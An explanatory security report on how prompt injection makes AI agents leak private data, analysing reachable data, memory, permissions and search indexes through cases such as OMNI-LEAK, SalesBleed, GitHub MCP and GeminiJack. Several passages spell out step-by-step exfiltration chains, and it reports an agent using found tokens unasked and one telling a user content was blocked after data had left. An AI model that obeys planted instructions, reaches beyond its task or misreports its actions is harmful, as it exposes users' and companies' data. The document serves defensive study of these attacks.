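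To find what an agent can reach, a reviewer has to check, for each file, whether any of the agent's tools can open it. The setting in Antigravity blocked one route to .env but left another open, so the agent could still reach the file. Blocking access properly would mean making the file unreadable to the account that runs the agent's commands.

The credentials then widen the set again. In PromptArmor's test, they included keys to a cloud computing account, which give access to whatever their permissions allow. An agent may also use such keys without any attacker involved. A post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, reports that the agent read a .env file, found access tokens for the messaging service Telegram and used them to contact Telegram. This is one user's account, but the steps are the same as those that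 lead from the setup guide to the database in Maya's company.

PromptArmor did not report the Antigravity attack privately because Google had indicated that it already knew of such risks. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google listed data exfiltration through prompt injection among Antigravity's known issues and was working on a fix.

### How memory carries the risk into later sessions

An agent with memory can leak data that none of its current tools can open. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that the agent may decide what to save. Suppose Maya's assistant reads a customer's record on Monday and saves a note about it. On Thursday she turns off its access to files and the database and asks it to browse the web. The note may still enter the assistant's context, and a malicious page could make the assistant leak it.

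So $C$, the starting point of the calculation, has to include everything that earlier sessions may have saved, which in the worst case is everything in their reachable sets. Disconnecting an app stops the agent from reading new data from it but does not delete what the agent has already saved.

Willison describes a July 2026 demonstration of such a theft. Claude's ordinary chat service could read memories of a user's past conversations and open web pages. Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following links one letter at a time. Anthropic has since stopped Claude's web tool from following links it finds on pages it opens. The stolen details were modest, but a memory built up over months of work could hold much more.

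Instructions, like data, can persist. Copilot Cowork automatically loads skills from the user's OneDrive folder, so one poisoned skill can affect many chats, according to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork*. Users can also schedule Cowork to run a task repeatedly while they are away, which gives an injection more chances to work unobserved.

An injection that arrives in a session that can't send data out can take effect in a later session that can. A reviewer who checks each session separately would approve both.

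### Tools that look for dangerous paths

Some security tools search automatically for routes from untrusted text to private data and out to an attacker. Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of the security company Snyk, introduced one such method, called toxic flow analysis. It graphs the order in which an agent might use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, then looks for dangerous sequences. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines a data leak flow as a combination of tools that meets Willison's three conditions.

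A reviewer can find everything an agent can reach with one calculation that has all its tools switched on. Adding a tool never makes the reachable set smaller, so the result covers everything that any smaller combination of tools can reach. Invariant Labs argues that a proper analysis has to consider every possible combination, which for 20 tools means $2^{20}$, or more than a million. Those combinations matter when the reviewer is deciding which tools to switch off.

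Snyk now offers the method in a scanner that finds the agents on a computer and examines their settings, skills, and tool names and descriptions. This can show that an agent has a mail tool and a web tool. But a tool's description does not show how many messages the user's account can open, or that a setup guide contains a password. The scanner could find the same toxic flow in Maya's assistant whether it exposed 200 items or 75,000. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (April 2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks called the method a primary technique for examining agents but still rated it "Assess".

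The tools that make up a dangerous path are common. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found 1,062 that an attacker could use in some part of a theft. These were on 370 servers, or 27 percent of the total. An attacker would have to combine most of them with another tool, such as a mail tool to send out what a file tool reads.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a program that looks for such combinations in the source code of an MCP server. It first identifies what each tool takes in and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools, it uses a language model to assess whether the first could supply something the second uses, or make the second possible. It then searches the resulting graph for chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a harmful action.

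On a sample of 100 servers, SCAN-MCP reported 20 chains, and the researchers reproduced 19 of them in an isolated test environment. The final tool did not cause the harm alone in any of the 19. Three scanners that examine tools one at a time reported no chains. In one confirmed chain, an agent opens an attacker's website, clicks its upload button and uploads a private file from the user's computer. Each tool worked as intended. The maker of a widely used browser tool first told the researchers that this was outside its security scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the tool handles file uploads.

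SCAN-MCP also misses chains. When Zha and colleagues turned off some of its filters, it found eight more real chains, along with many false alarms. The tool examines one server at a time and leaves out chains that cross servers, partly because tools can share data through files, web requests, prompts or credentials in ways that are hard to trace. A company that connects its mail through one server and its files through another would need a separate check of how the two combine.

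Older code analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep are widely used to trace data through programs, but they treat a call to a language model as a closed box. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that they therefore lose track of any data that passes through the model. Matching words before and after the call does not solve this, because the model may paraphrase what it read. An email can also change what an agent does without any of its text appearing in the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a certain tool only if an email contains the word "urgent".

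A reviewer can assume that any text in the context can influence any later tool call, which removes the need to trace data through the model. That assumption is safe, but it flags nearly every agent that reads mail and can open web pages. To tell a small risk from a large one, the reviewer also needs to list what each account can open and search those files and messages for working credentials. In Maya's company, the list would contain 25,000 items, and the search would find the password to the other 50,000.

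## Whose permissions does the agent use, and why do access controls not stop the leak?

When an agent opens a file, the system that stores the file checks whether the account making the request may read it. During the theft from Rovo, the agent used the user's account, so each check passed. How much data an attacker can steal despite these checks depends on which account the agent uses. Programmers faced this problem long before language models existed.

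### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a company folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. That folder also held the billing file. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, chose it for the debugging notes, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

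Hardy said the accident happened because the compiler had authority from two sources. It wrote the debugging notes for the customer and the statistics for Tymshare, but it could not specify which authority the operating system should apply to each write. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the folder exposed, and banning writes to the whole folder would have blocked customers with a legitimate reason to write there.

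Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose one authority for each request. If it opened the debugging file with the customer's authority, an attempt to write to the billing file would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the method did not extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit a program to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name, and nobody could give it a capability for the billing file without having one.

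Hardy's remedies work less well for agents because the compiler's own user caused the harm in his example, whereas the user is the victim of an indirect prompt injection. If the agent makes every request with the user's authority, an attacker can still get whatever the user is allowed to read. Hardy mentions in passing the related problem of Trojan horses, harmful programs that look useful and do their damage with the authority of whoever runs them. Capabilities also help less, because a compiler's code fixes which capability it uses for each job, while an agent's model chooses after reading a context that may include the attacker's text.

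*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) gave the first formal definition of a program that is free from confused deputy attacks. It related this definition to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted results. That requirement is hard for an agent to meet, because people use agents so that an incoming email can affect what the agent does next.

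### Three ways to give an agent access

An agent with delegated permission can read whatever its user is allowed to read. An agent with a token, a string that a program presents in place of a password, can read whatever the token gives access to, which may be everything in someone's account. An agent with a service account has its own identity and permissions, whoever is using it.

Suppose that at Maya's company, Tom, an intern, can open 1,000 items, Maya can open 25,000, and Ines, the finance director, can open 90,000, including all 50,000 customer records. The company is choosing how to set up an assistant that all three will use. The table counts only what the permissions open directly, not what the assistant could open with any passwords it finds.

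| Arrangement | Tom asks | Maya asks | Ines asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated permission | 1,000 | 25,000 | 90,000 |
| Token that opens all of Maya's account | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Service account for the customer database | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Only what both the service account and the user may read | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

Delegated permission stops Tom from using the assistant to read Ines's files, but an attacker gains far more by hijacking the assistant while Ines is using it than while Tom is. Glean's *Agent identity*, an announcement from a company that sells workplace search and agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets. When a senior employee runs it, the agent inherits all of that person's access, which is much more than the job requires. It may not work at all when a junior employee runs it.

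A service account avoids both problems, and it suits agents that run on a schedule with nobody signed in. It also makes logs clearer. According to Glean's documentation, an agent with its own account is logged under its own name, while one that borrows a user's identity is logged as that user.

But a service account can give employees data they aren't allowed to open themselves. Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) describes this as the most serious risk with agents on Salesforce, which companies use to store customer records. In the table, Tom can ask about any of the 50,000 customers even though he has no access to the database. An outsider who hijacks the assistant can reach the same records no matter who is using it.

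The last row shows a stricter arrangement, which Microsoft uses in one of its toolkits for building agents. The agent can read an item only if both its own account and the user's have permission. This protects the customer records when Tom or Maya uses the assistant, but not when Ines does.

### A token for the whole account

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what an access token with broad permissions can expose. In its demonstration, a malicious issue on a public project made an agent leak data from private projects through GitHub's MCP server. The test account had one public project, a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues.

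The request concerned one public project, but the agent could also read all the private ones because the server uses the user's account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. The agent's pull request published the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub's permission checks allowed the theft because the agent acted with the permissions of the account's owner, who may read the private projects and propose changes to the public one. Invariant Labs says the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. It recommends giving an agent access to only the projects its task needs, and offers a rule that limits an agent to one project per session. That rule would have blocked this theft, because the agent had to read one project and write to another.

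By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. According to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does. The agent can then open private projects without asking, so it can reach more data even though no permission on GitHub has changed.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a scan for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public projects. The scan can stop an agent from pasting a token into a public comment, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move house doesn't have the recognisable format of a token.

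### Agents with more access than their users

Supabase, which provides databases for apps, supports row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows of a table each user may read. For example, a rule can let customers see only their own support tickets. In 2025, the security firm General Analysis showed how an agent connected through Supabase's MCP server could leak data that these rules protected.

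Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes an account of one such attack. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects to the database using a role called service_role, which bypasses row-level rules. One ticket contains injected instructions. The assistant follows them, reads a private table of access tokens, and adds the contents to the same ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

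In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objects that the server does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", but acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. General Analysis and Supabase therefore agree that the database enforced its rules, but the rules exempted the agent's role. The attacker's account was still subject to those rules, and it could read the stolen tokens because they were now in the attacker's ticket.

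Supabase had tried to make the model ignore such instructions. It wrapped query results in warnings, tested them on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Willison notes that a read-only mode would have stopped this theft by preventing the assistant from writing to the ticket. However, the assistant could still have read the tokens and leaked them through another tool. Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to a database that holds real customers' data. It said no customer had reported a leak through the server.

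A service account can also let an attacker steal data when no user is present. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes such an attack by the security firm Zenity on an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents. Zenity modeled the agent on a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and Microsoft had promoted as an example. Zenity's agent started work whenever anyone emailed it.

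Zenity had already got the agent to reveal the names of its files and tools. Zenity then emailed it an injection requesting the contents of a file that listed customer accounts and the employees responsible for them. The agent emailed back the whole file. In a second email, Zenity requested customer records from a connected Salesforce database, and the agent sent dozens of them, as many as fitted in one message.

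The file in this replica had only about ten rows, though Sharbat estimates that such an agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. Nobody attacked McKinsey's own agent, but the replica shows why "the same permissions as the user" has no clear meaning for an agent that answers email from strangers. The only person interacting with the agent was the attacker, who had no right to any of the data, so the agent had to use the access its builders had given it.

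Zenity reported the flaw in February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it in April and paid an $8,000 reward. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter for injections, and Sharbat warned that attackers could get past it by rewording their injections. Another firm, Capsule Security, has since found that attackers could use public forms to make agents on Copilot Studio and Salesforce leak company data, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*. Microsoft and Salesforce have patched those flaws.

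### SalesBleed

On 24 September 2026, Zenity published a set of flaws called SalesBleed in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. The attack began with a Web-to-Lead form, a standard Salesforce feature that lets visitors to a company's website submit their details. Each submission becomes a "lead", a record of a possible customer. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an attacker could put an injection in the form without an account at the company.

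The injection stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to deal with that lead. The agent then looked up other records and put details such as company names and deal sizes into an image address. A Salesforce safeguard should have removed links to unapproved sites, but it mishandled certain addresses, so the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, adds that the agent could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content even though the data had already left.

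Published accounts differ on whose permissions the agent used. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) attributes the access to permissions granted to the agent itself. Antipov writes that the agent could read other records that the employee using it had the right to read.

Salesforce's own training material supports Antipov. *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* explains that agents for employees are "logged in as the person they're helping" and have the same permissions. Agents that serve customers run under a dedicated account. In SalesBleed, an employee was asking, so the agent almost certainly read data with that employee's permissions. The two descriptions of the agent's access may refer to different limits. In Zenity's test, the agent's query tool covered both leads and customer accounts, and the employee's permissions would then determine which of those records it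 returned.

How much the attacker could steal depended on who happened to open the lead. The agent might reach only a few records if a trainee opened it, but might expose the whole customer list if a sales director did. The injection also stayed in the lead, and as Antipov points out, each new request about that lead gave it another chance to work.

Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Salesforce fixed the link safeguard in August, and by 21 September Zenity had confirmed that the whole attack was fixed, along with a related flaw that let the agent post phishing messages in Slack. 三村 found no public evidence that real attackers had used the attack.

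Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, reports that Salesforce has since given its customers an alternative to full delegated permission, a feature called Agent Identity, which it announced on 3 December. With this feature, a user could, for example, let an agent read account details and draft an email but not send it without review. An agent limited in this way could still read an injection in a lead, but an attacker could steal fewer records through it.

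### OMNI-LEAK: waiting for a privileged user

In *OMNI-LEAK* (February 2026), Naik, Culligan and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Toyota Motor Europe tested what happens when an attacker deliberately waits. They built an office assistant from three agents. An orchestrator takes the user's question and divides the work, a database agent turns questions into database queries, and a notification agent sends email.

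The database had a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. The database agent could not read the private table, or even find out that it existed, unless the person asking had the right privilege. An attacker without that privilege therefore could not get the numbers by asking directly, however they worded the question.

Instead, the attacker puts an injection in the public table, in the field for a department's name. The theft then goes as follows:

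1. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department an employee works in.
2. The database agent reads the injection while looking for the answer.
3. It fetches the social security numbers, which it may do because this user is privileged.
4. It passes them to the orchestrator with an instruction to email them to the attacker's address.
5. The orchestrator has the notification agent send the email.

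Naik and colleagues do not specify how the injection gets into the table. They suggest the attacker could be a junior employee with permission to add entries, or a customer whose complaint the company files automatically.

The researchers tested five models with ten attacks, each in two versions. In one version, the attacker knew the names of the tables and columns and could include the exact database command. In the other, more realistic version, the attacker did not know these names. The researchers combined each version of every attack with five harmless questions and three database sizes, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a theft only if the correct numbers arrived at the attacker's address.

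The main measure is the expected number of user questions per successful theft. For $N$ runs with $k$ thefts, it is

$$E = \left\lceil \frac{N}{k} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The table gives $E$ for tables of 5, 20 and 100 rows, in that order. Each value comes from 500 runs, so 500 means a single theft.

| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
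| GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, no thefts, no thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

A few values differ between the paper's tables. GPT-4.1 mini's 9 appears elsewhere as 13, and Gemini's first 17 appears as 33. The broad pattern is the same with either set of values.

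Hiding the database layout helped somewhat with GPT-4.1 and very little with Gemini. The size of the database had no consistent effect on how often the attack worked, but a successful attack took every social security number, whether there were 5, 20 or 100. Naik and colleagues suggest that large company databases may also be at risk, but this is an extrapolation, since their biggest table had only 100 rows.

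The figures are averages over all ten attacks, but a real attacker would try to use the best one. Against GPT-4.1, an attack that combined several kinds of persuasion needed only 10, 17 and 10 questions even when the attacker did not know the layout. With the largest database and an attacker who knew the layout, the attacks also reduced the share of users' questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly from 92 percent to 62 percent. A run of bad answers might lead someone to look at the table and find the injection.

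### Where Claude Sonnet 4 held and where it did not

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt to make it email the numbers. Naik and colleagues also tested two simpler systems with no notification agent. There, the injection told the database agent to copy the numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. Otherwise, the attacks were almost identical. The results for Sonnet 4, again for the three database sizes, were quite different:

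| System | Where the numbers should go | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent alone | Public table | 15, 10, 12 | No thefts |
| Orchestrator and database agent | Public table | 12, 9, 10 | 78, 450, 500 |
| Orchestrator, database and notification agents | Attacker's email | No thefts | No thefts |
| The same with report and calendar agents | Attacker's email | No thefts | No thefts |

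In the email version, the database agent often recognised the strange department name as an injection and ignored it. In one run of the copying version, it treated the same kind of text as a genuine message about a blocked request. Naik and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model to notice phishing and that an unfamiliar email address gave the attack away, but they did not test this. A company that had tested Sonnet 4 only with the email attacks would have missed a weakness that an insider could exploit about once in ten questions.

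How much a strong model protected the system depended on which role it had. When Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the email attack needed between 6 and 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini read the injection first and paraphrased it, which hid its purpose from Sonnet 4. With the roles reversed, the attack failed in four of the six conditions and needed 84 and 250 questions in the other two. This suggests putting the most resistant model where the system reads text from strangers, although the team tested only this pair.

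### How long would an attacker have to wait?

Naik and colleagues estimate that even a success rate of 1 in 500 could leak sensitive data within five days at a company of 100 people. The figure works if each person asks one relevant question a day, which makes 500 questions in five days. They write that with weaker models or at larger companies, the leak could happen within minutes.

The estimate assumes that all 100 employees are privileged. In the experiment, the user was always privileged, and all five questions were about departments, the field where the attacker had put the injection. If only five of the 100 employees could read the private table, the expected wait at the same rate would rise to 100 working days, although leaving the injection in place takes no effort.

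All five models date from 2025, and newer ones resist injections better. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed about 1 in 476 of OpenAI's automated tests. Those tests used different attacks, so the rates are not directly comparable. But 1 in 476 is close to the rate in the five-day estimate, so even a failure rate this low gives little protection to a system that answers hundreds of questions.

### What a permission check can do

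A permission check typically considers the account making the request, the item and the action. When Ines asks to see the salary file, her assistant uses her account to request it. If an injection makes the assistant fetch the file, it sends the same request. A rule that depends only on the account, item and action has to allow both requests or refuse both. To treat them differently, a system would need information about what led the assistant to make each request, which an access-control list does not record.

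The access check still limits what an attacker can take, however persuasive the injection is. In OMNI-LEAK, when an unprivileged user made the request, the database agent could not fetch the social security numbers even if the injection fully controlled it. No model in these tests offered a comparable guarantee. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, resisted the injection in one arrangement but failed in another.

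That protection covers only the private table. Once a hijacked agent has copied the numbers into the public table, anyone who can open that table can read them, even though the private table's access-control list is unchanged.

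## How does a search index come to hold documents that should be out of reach?

A search index for an AI assistant is a copy of a company's documents. Like the public table in OMNI-LEAK, this copy is not protected by the originals' access-control lists. A restricted file can therefore leak through the index even if nobody has changed the file's permissions.

### Where the permissions get lost

A search index can come to hold documents that should be out of reach if something goes wrong when the indexing program reads the documents, saves the passages or updates them later, or when the company tries to keep certain documents away from AI.

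The indexing program has to open every document that anyone might later search for. The simplest way to allow this is to give it an administrator's account, which can open everything. When the program opens a salary file, the file server checks the administrator's permissions and allows the request. When an employee later asks the assistant about salaries, the server doesn't check the employee's permissions, because the assistant searches the index and never opens the file.

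The program then saves each passage as a new record in a different database. It copies the original file's access-control list to each passage only if a developer has set it up to do so. Without that copy, the assistant can show the salary file to a contractor, as in the earlier example.

Copied permissions also go out of date. If a file's owner removes a colleague's access, the index keeps the old list until the indexing program next reads the file. Many lists name groups instead of people, so somebody who leaves the human resources department can lose access to thousands of files without any file's list changing. An index that has copied the names of the group's members would still treat that person as a member. Deletions are also easy to miss, because a program that updates the index by going through the existing files never comes across the deleted ones and has to check for them separately.

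Finally, a company may want to keep some documents away from AI even when the person asking is allowed to read them. It can label those documents and set a rule that the assistant must leave them out. The rule works only if the indexing program or the assistant applies it correctly to every document, wherever the document is stored.

### Three faults that look alike

These mistakes can all end with an assistant revealing a sensitive document, but they break different rules:

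| What the index does | May the person open the document? | Did the company allow AI to use it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a person text they may not read | No | Not for this person | A salary file indexed without its access-control list |
| Gives an AI text that the company meant to withhold from it | Yes | No | An email with a label that should exclude it |
| Makes an open but obscure document easy to find | Yes | Yes, usually by default | A folder shared with all staff by mistake |

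Each fault needs its own test. An administrator can find missing permissions by signing in as a junior employee and asking about salaries. To test a label, the administrator can put it on a harmless message and ask the assistant what the message says. Neither test would flag the folder shared by mistake, because the assistant is following the permissions it has, so somebody has to notice that those permissions are wrong.

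The faults also affect the reachable set differently. Missing permissions add documents the user could never open. In Maya's company, 30,000 wrongly indexed personnel files would raise the number of items her assistant can reach from 75,000 to 105,000. A failed label puts back documents that the company had removed from the assistant's reach. A folder shared by mistake may already be in the set, if the assistant can open whatever its user can. Indexing the folder then makes an attacker more likely to find something in it.

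OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has an entry called *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. It covers poor access controls, planted content and the recovery of text from embeddings, the vectors that represent text. OWASP also warns that when several groups of users share a vector store, one group's question can bring up another group's passages. If those groups are different companies, missing permissions could expose one customer's documents to another.

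SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the entry ninth in the 2026 edition, with prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. The entry was eighth in 2025, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* describes its scope as unchanged. The ranking is mainly a community vote, which OWASP checked against 6,639 classified incidents, so ninth place does not mean that indexing faults are rare. A salary file that leaked through an index could also count as disclosure of sensitive information.

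*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides related problems among three categories. It lists authorisation failures in RAG under data leakage, reuse of old context under disclosure between contexts, and changes caused by refreshing the index under model drift. A company that assigns each category to a different team could end up with nobody responsible for the index as a whole. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, found that many papers mention leakage but few state exactly which kind they protect against.

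### Deleted documents that remain searchable

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, measured how long Microsoft 365 Copilot kept using information after someone had deleted it. They stored test documents in SharePoint, deleted some of them, and asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until its answer changed. In other trials, they removed the relevant text but kept the document. The average times were:

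| Information removed | Whole document deleted | Text removed, document kept |
|---|---|---|
| False report planted by the attacker | 42 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Genuine document | 164 seconds | 183 seconds |

Copilot searched a stored copy of the documents and updated that copy from time to time, so its answer could include a link to a file that had since been deleted. The link produced an error when the user clicked it. Copilot ran a compliance check before showing an answer, but the check did not cover whether the source still existed.

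RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how a three-minute delay could matter. An owner might share a confidential document with the wrong person, then withdraw access before that person opens it. Under ordinary file permissions, nothing would have leaked. But if Copilot indexed the document in the meantime, the person might still get its contents by asking Copilot a question. The team measured the delay after deletions, not after permission changes, so the three-minute figure may not apply to this case.

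The delay may also be longer in a real company. In a related test, the team planted a false report with instructions for Copilot to ignore other documents on the subject. The report took 74 seconds to change Copilot's answers when there were 100 genuine documents. With 500 genuine documents and 50 planted ones, the change took nearly seven minutes. The researchers did not test larger collections, and Microsoft may have changed the system since 2024.

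An agent can also copy removed text into a new document before the index is updated. When the researchers removed genuine text but kept its document, Copilot could still do this for about 143 seconds. The new document would have its own access-control list and be indexed like any other, so updating the index would remove the old passage but leave the copy. An injection could cause an agent that can create files to make such a copy without its user noticing.

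Updating the index immediately after every change would remove the delay, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that it would also need more computing power and make answers slower. They consider some delay acceptable for public documents and others with little confidential content. But a company usually puts its sensitive and ordinary documents through the same indexing system.

### Private code in a search engine's cache

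An index outside the company can keep restricted documents for much longer. In 2024, the security company Lasso found that Microsoft's public Copilot could reveal code from one of Lasso's own private software projects on GitHub. Someone had briefly made the project public by mistake, and Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) explains that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved the pages during that time. By then, GitHub returned an error to anyone without permission, but Copilot still answered from what appeared to be Bing's saved copy.

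Lasso then looked for other repositories in the same position:

1. It used a public archive of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at any point in 2024.
2. It tried to open each one on GitHub and kept those that returned a "not found" error.
3. It searched Bing for the missing repositories and collected any saved pages.
4. It scanned those pages for passwords, access keys and the names of internal software packages.

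The search recovered pages from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft itself. Lasso found more than 300 private keys and other secrets, as well as the names of over 100 internal packages. An attacker could publish malicious software under those names, and a company's systems might download it by mistake.

These figures describe Bing's cache, and Lasso does not report asking Copilot about all 20,580 repositories. They also include deleted repositories, because GitHub shows the same error for deleted and private repositories. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) attributes the findings to Lasso, so it is not a separate count.

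The keys matter most for an agent's reachable set, because an agent that found one in an old index might use it to reach data that was never in the index. Lasso (2025) said that some of the exposed credentials gave unauthorised access to company systems, and advised the affected organisations to replace or cancel their credentials.

Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024. Microsoft rated it low severity and considered the caching acceptable, but by January 2025 it had removed Bing's links to saved pages and blocked public access to the site that held them. People could no longer open the pages directly, but Copilot could still use them. Lasso then asked Copilot about a repository that GitHub no longer showed, which contained a tool involved in a lawsuit Microsoft had brought. Copilot returned code from the repository.

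As with the secret file in Google's Antigravity, blocking one route had little effect while another stayed open. To put the code out of reach, Microsoft would have had to delete the saved copy or stop Copilot from using it.

### Confidential mail that Copilot was meant to ignore

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails that companies had tried to exclude from it. Their administrators had set up data loss prevention policies, which block certain uses of sensitive data. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows one that tells Copilot not to process any email or document labelled "Confidential". A bug, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, made Copilot ignore these policies for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

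Office365ITPros tested the rule after Microsoft repaired it, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not reveal the contents because of the label. This suggests that the email was still searchable and that the rule took effect only when Copilot was about to use the email. Such a rule leaves the document in the index, so the document is protected only if every search applies the rule correctly. The refusal can also reveal that a document about the subject exists.

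Customers first reported the bug on 21 January, and Microsoft issued a notice on 3 February. According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft began releasing a fix within three hours of logging the problem. The fix took much longer to reach everyone, and Microsoft was still monitoring its progress on 19 February. The Stack could not establish whether the bug began on 21 January or earlier.

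The first notice may have made the problem easy to overlook. It described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which does not make clear to an administrator that a security policy has failed. According to The Stack, it went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it.

The inbox appeared unaffected, but replies often include the messages they answer. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) therefore presumes that Copilot could read whole conversations, including incoming messages, through the Sent Items folder. A rule that protects the inbox does little for a message if the reply contains a full copy of it.

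Microsoft told The Stack that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said Copilot had returned emails the user had written, from the user's own folders. The access-control lists had worked, and nothing in the published accounts contradicts this. Microsoft also acknowledged Copilot should have excluded the protected emails.

An injection can steal data without giving the user any new access, as EchoLeak did. Labels help against such attacks because they can keep a document out of the AI's context even when the user is allowed to open it. For users affected by CW1226324, labelled emails that should have been kept out could enter that context. An attacker might then have used an injection in an ordinary message to tell Copilot to look for them.

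An attacker would still have needed a working injection and an outlet for the data, and Microsoft had closed EchoLeak's outlet months earlier. There is no public evidence that anyone used the bug to steal mail. When The Stack asked whether sensitive data had left any organisation, Microsoft did not answer, and it later commented only on what users were authorised to see. A full assessment would need to check whether Copilot had read labelled emails in the same session as text from outsiders, and whether it had then sent anything out.

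### One index for mail, calendar and documents

Even an index that follows every permission can help an attacker, because it makes a large collection easy to search. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that mistakes in access settings are very common in companies with thousands of employees. Suppose a manager shares a folder of redundancy plans with everyone so that three colleagues can open it. The plans may go unnoticed for years because nobody else knows where to look. Once the company indexes the folder, an employee who asks whether job cuts are coming could get an answer drawn from the plans.

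An attacker benefits in the same way. The injection does not need to give a file's name or location, only to describe what the attacker wants. An attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, which lets companies search and work across their business software, shows how this could happen. The security firm Noma Security found the flaw in 2025 and called it GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the attack:

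1. The attacker puts hidden instructions in an email, calendar invitation or shared document. They tell Gemini to search for certain terms and put the results into an image address on the attacker's site.
2. An employee later searches for something related, and Gemini retrieves the attacker's text along with the genuine results.
3. Gemini follows the instructions and searches the company's Google Workspace data for the attacker's terms.
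4. Gemini includes the image in its answer. The employee's browser requests the image and thereby sends the data to the attacker.

In Noma's example, the employee asks to see the company's budgets, and this question brings the injection into Gemini's context. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that the attacker could make Gemini search for documents containing words such as "confidential", "salary" or "API key". The employee would still get the budget information and might have no reason to suspect anything.

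This gave the attacker more control than in EchoLeak, where the victim's question had to bring the sensitive information into Copilot's context. It also means a review of what employees normally ask for would underestimate the possible loss. An employee might use Gemini only to look up budgets, but an injection could use the same search feature to look for passwords.

The index covered several kinds of data. An administrator chose the data sources in advance, and according to Noma, the system then had continuing access to them for every user's questions. A calendar invitation could therefore lead to a search of email and documents. If a search about budgets had been limited to the finance folder, the same injection could not have reached any email.

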